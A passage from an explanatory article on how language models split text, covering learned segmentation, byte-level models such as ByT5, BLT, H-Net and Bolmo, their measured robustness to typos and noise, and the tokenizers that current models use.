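A model can also learn its segmentation during training. Meyer (2026), in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs*, built two models that consider every way of dividing a word into pieces of up to five characters. Training raises the probability of a text summed over all these segmentations. Pieces that make the text easier to predict contribute more to the sum, so the model gradually assigns them higher probability. To keep the calculation manageable, the model predicts each piece from the preceding characters, regardless of how it segmented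 them. It therefore reads single characters and uses larger pieces only for its predictions. This means "superb" could never be a misleading input token, but the input is several times as long as with byte-pair encoding.

Meyer trained the models on either 10 million or 100 million words and compared them with ordinary models of the same basic design. With 100 million words, the version based on DeBERTa averaged 53.7% on tests without further training, compared with 49.4% for ordinary DeBERTa. The version based on GPT-2 barely beat ordinary GPT-2, by 50.8% to 50.6%. After fine-tuning on specific tasks, both versions were slightly behind their ordinary counterparts. With 10 million words, the GPT-2 version stayed ahead even after fine-tuning, by 66.6% to 63.8%.

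The learned cuts are often odd. The GPT-2 version split "jumping" into "jumpi" and "ng", and the five-character limit means words like "kitchen" can't stay whole. The cuts matched word parts better than random cuts did, but less well than those made by a program designed to find word parts. Meyer trained both models from scratch, and the DeBERTa version took about five times as many GPU hours as ordinary DeBERTa. Meyer didn't test either model on misspelled or invented words, so their robustness to such words is unknown.

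### Reading bytes instead of tokens

ByT5's approach removes the learned vocabulary, and with it the glitch tokens that arise when the tokenizer and the model are trained on different texts, but it makes the input longer. TokSuite measured an average of 4.40 tokens per English word and 7.72 per Farsi word for ByT5, compared with 1.26 and 1.94 for Llama-3.2. The number of comparisons that attention makes grows with the square of the input length, so an English text with 3.5 times as many tokens requires about 12 times as many comparisons. The model also has to assemble every word from its letters.

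TokenMonster also needs many tokens for Farsi. Its English vocabulary suits the language so poorly that it uses 7.74 tokens per word, even more than ByT5. But splitting words into small pieces doesn't alone explain its robustness, because on Farsi with added vowel marks it lost 21% while ByT5 lost 42%.

Newer byte-level models shorten the sequence by grouping bytes inside the model. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) uses a small model to predict each next byte and starts a new group where the prediction is uncertain, often at the beginning of a word. A large network then processes one vector per group, and a smaller one turns the result back into bytes. H-Net learns the boundaries along with the rest of the model. It compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes and starts a new group where they differ strongly.

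These groups can go wrong too. In "superbizarre", the letters of "superb" are easy to predict but the "i" that follows is not, so BLT might place a boundary after "superb", as BERT does. BLT would still have access to the individual bytes, which BERT doesn't, but no one seems to have tested it on such words.

In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, the grouping models were less robust than ByT5 to spelling and grammar errors. BLT, with one billion parameters, had the same average loss as the released Llama-3.2-1B, 21%, and nearly the same accuracy on the original questions, 73% against 75%. It lost 6% on English typos and similar noise, but 23% on noise in other languages. The one-billion-parameter version of Bolmo, a byte-level model made from an existing subword model, lost 23% on English noise, more than any of the 14 TokSuite models. The seven-billion-parameter version lost 11%. Altıntaş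 and colleagues suspect that learned grouping has the same weaknesses as a tokenizer because it depends on the training data. These results are uncertain because they again compare released models.

Bolmo shows that developers can convert an existing model to a byte-level one. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) did the same with Llama-3.2 3B, using it as the teacher for an H-Net. The researchers then fine-tuned the original and the converted models on altered versions of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text. On text with spaces between all characters, the original stayed at 46.6 after ten rounds of training, while a byte-level version rose from 48.8 to 56.1. The byte-level model therefore gained more from training on altered text, but this doesn't show that it is robust without such training.

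Another method calculates byte probabilities from a finished subword model, without any training. Altıntaş and colleagues applied it to their Gemma-2 model, and the average loss fell from 26% to 17%, as low as TokenMonster's. But accuracy on the original questions fell from 86% to 65%, so the converted model probably got fewer altered questions right than before. Testing 40 questions also took several hours instead of a few minutes.

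### What current models use

Despite these alternatives, BPE remains the standard. Meister wrote in August 2026 that nearly all current large language models use subword segmentation, and that BPE is the most common kind. The tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 use it, and so does Mistral's Tekken. Rathore and colleagues also list DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Developers often reuse an older tokenizer without much testing, as Meta did when it used GPT-2's tokenizer for its OPT models. Testing a new one properly means training a model with it, which can take weeks.

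Less is public about the leading closed models of late 2026. The online reports of glitch tokens in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 suggest these models still have fixed vocabularies, but don't show which algorithm splits text into tokens.
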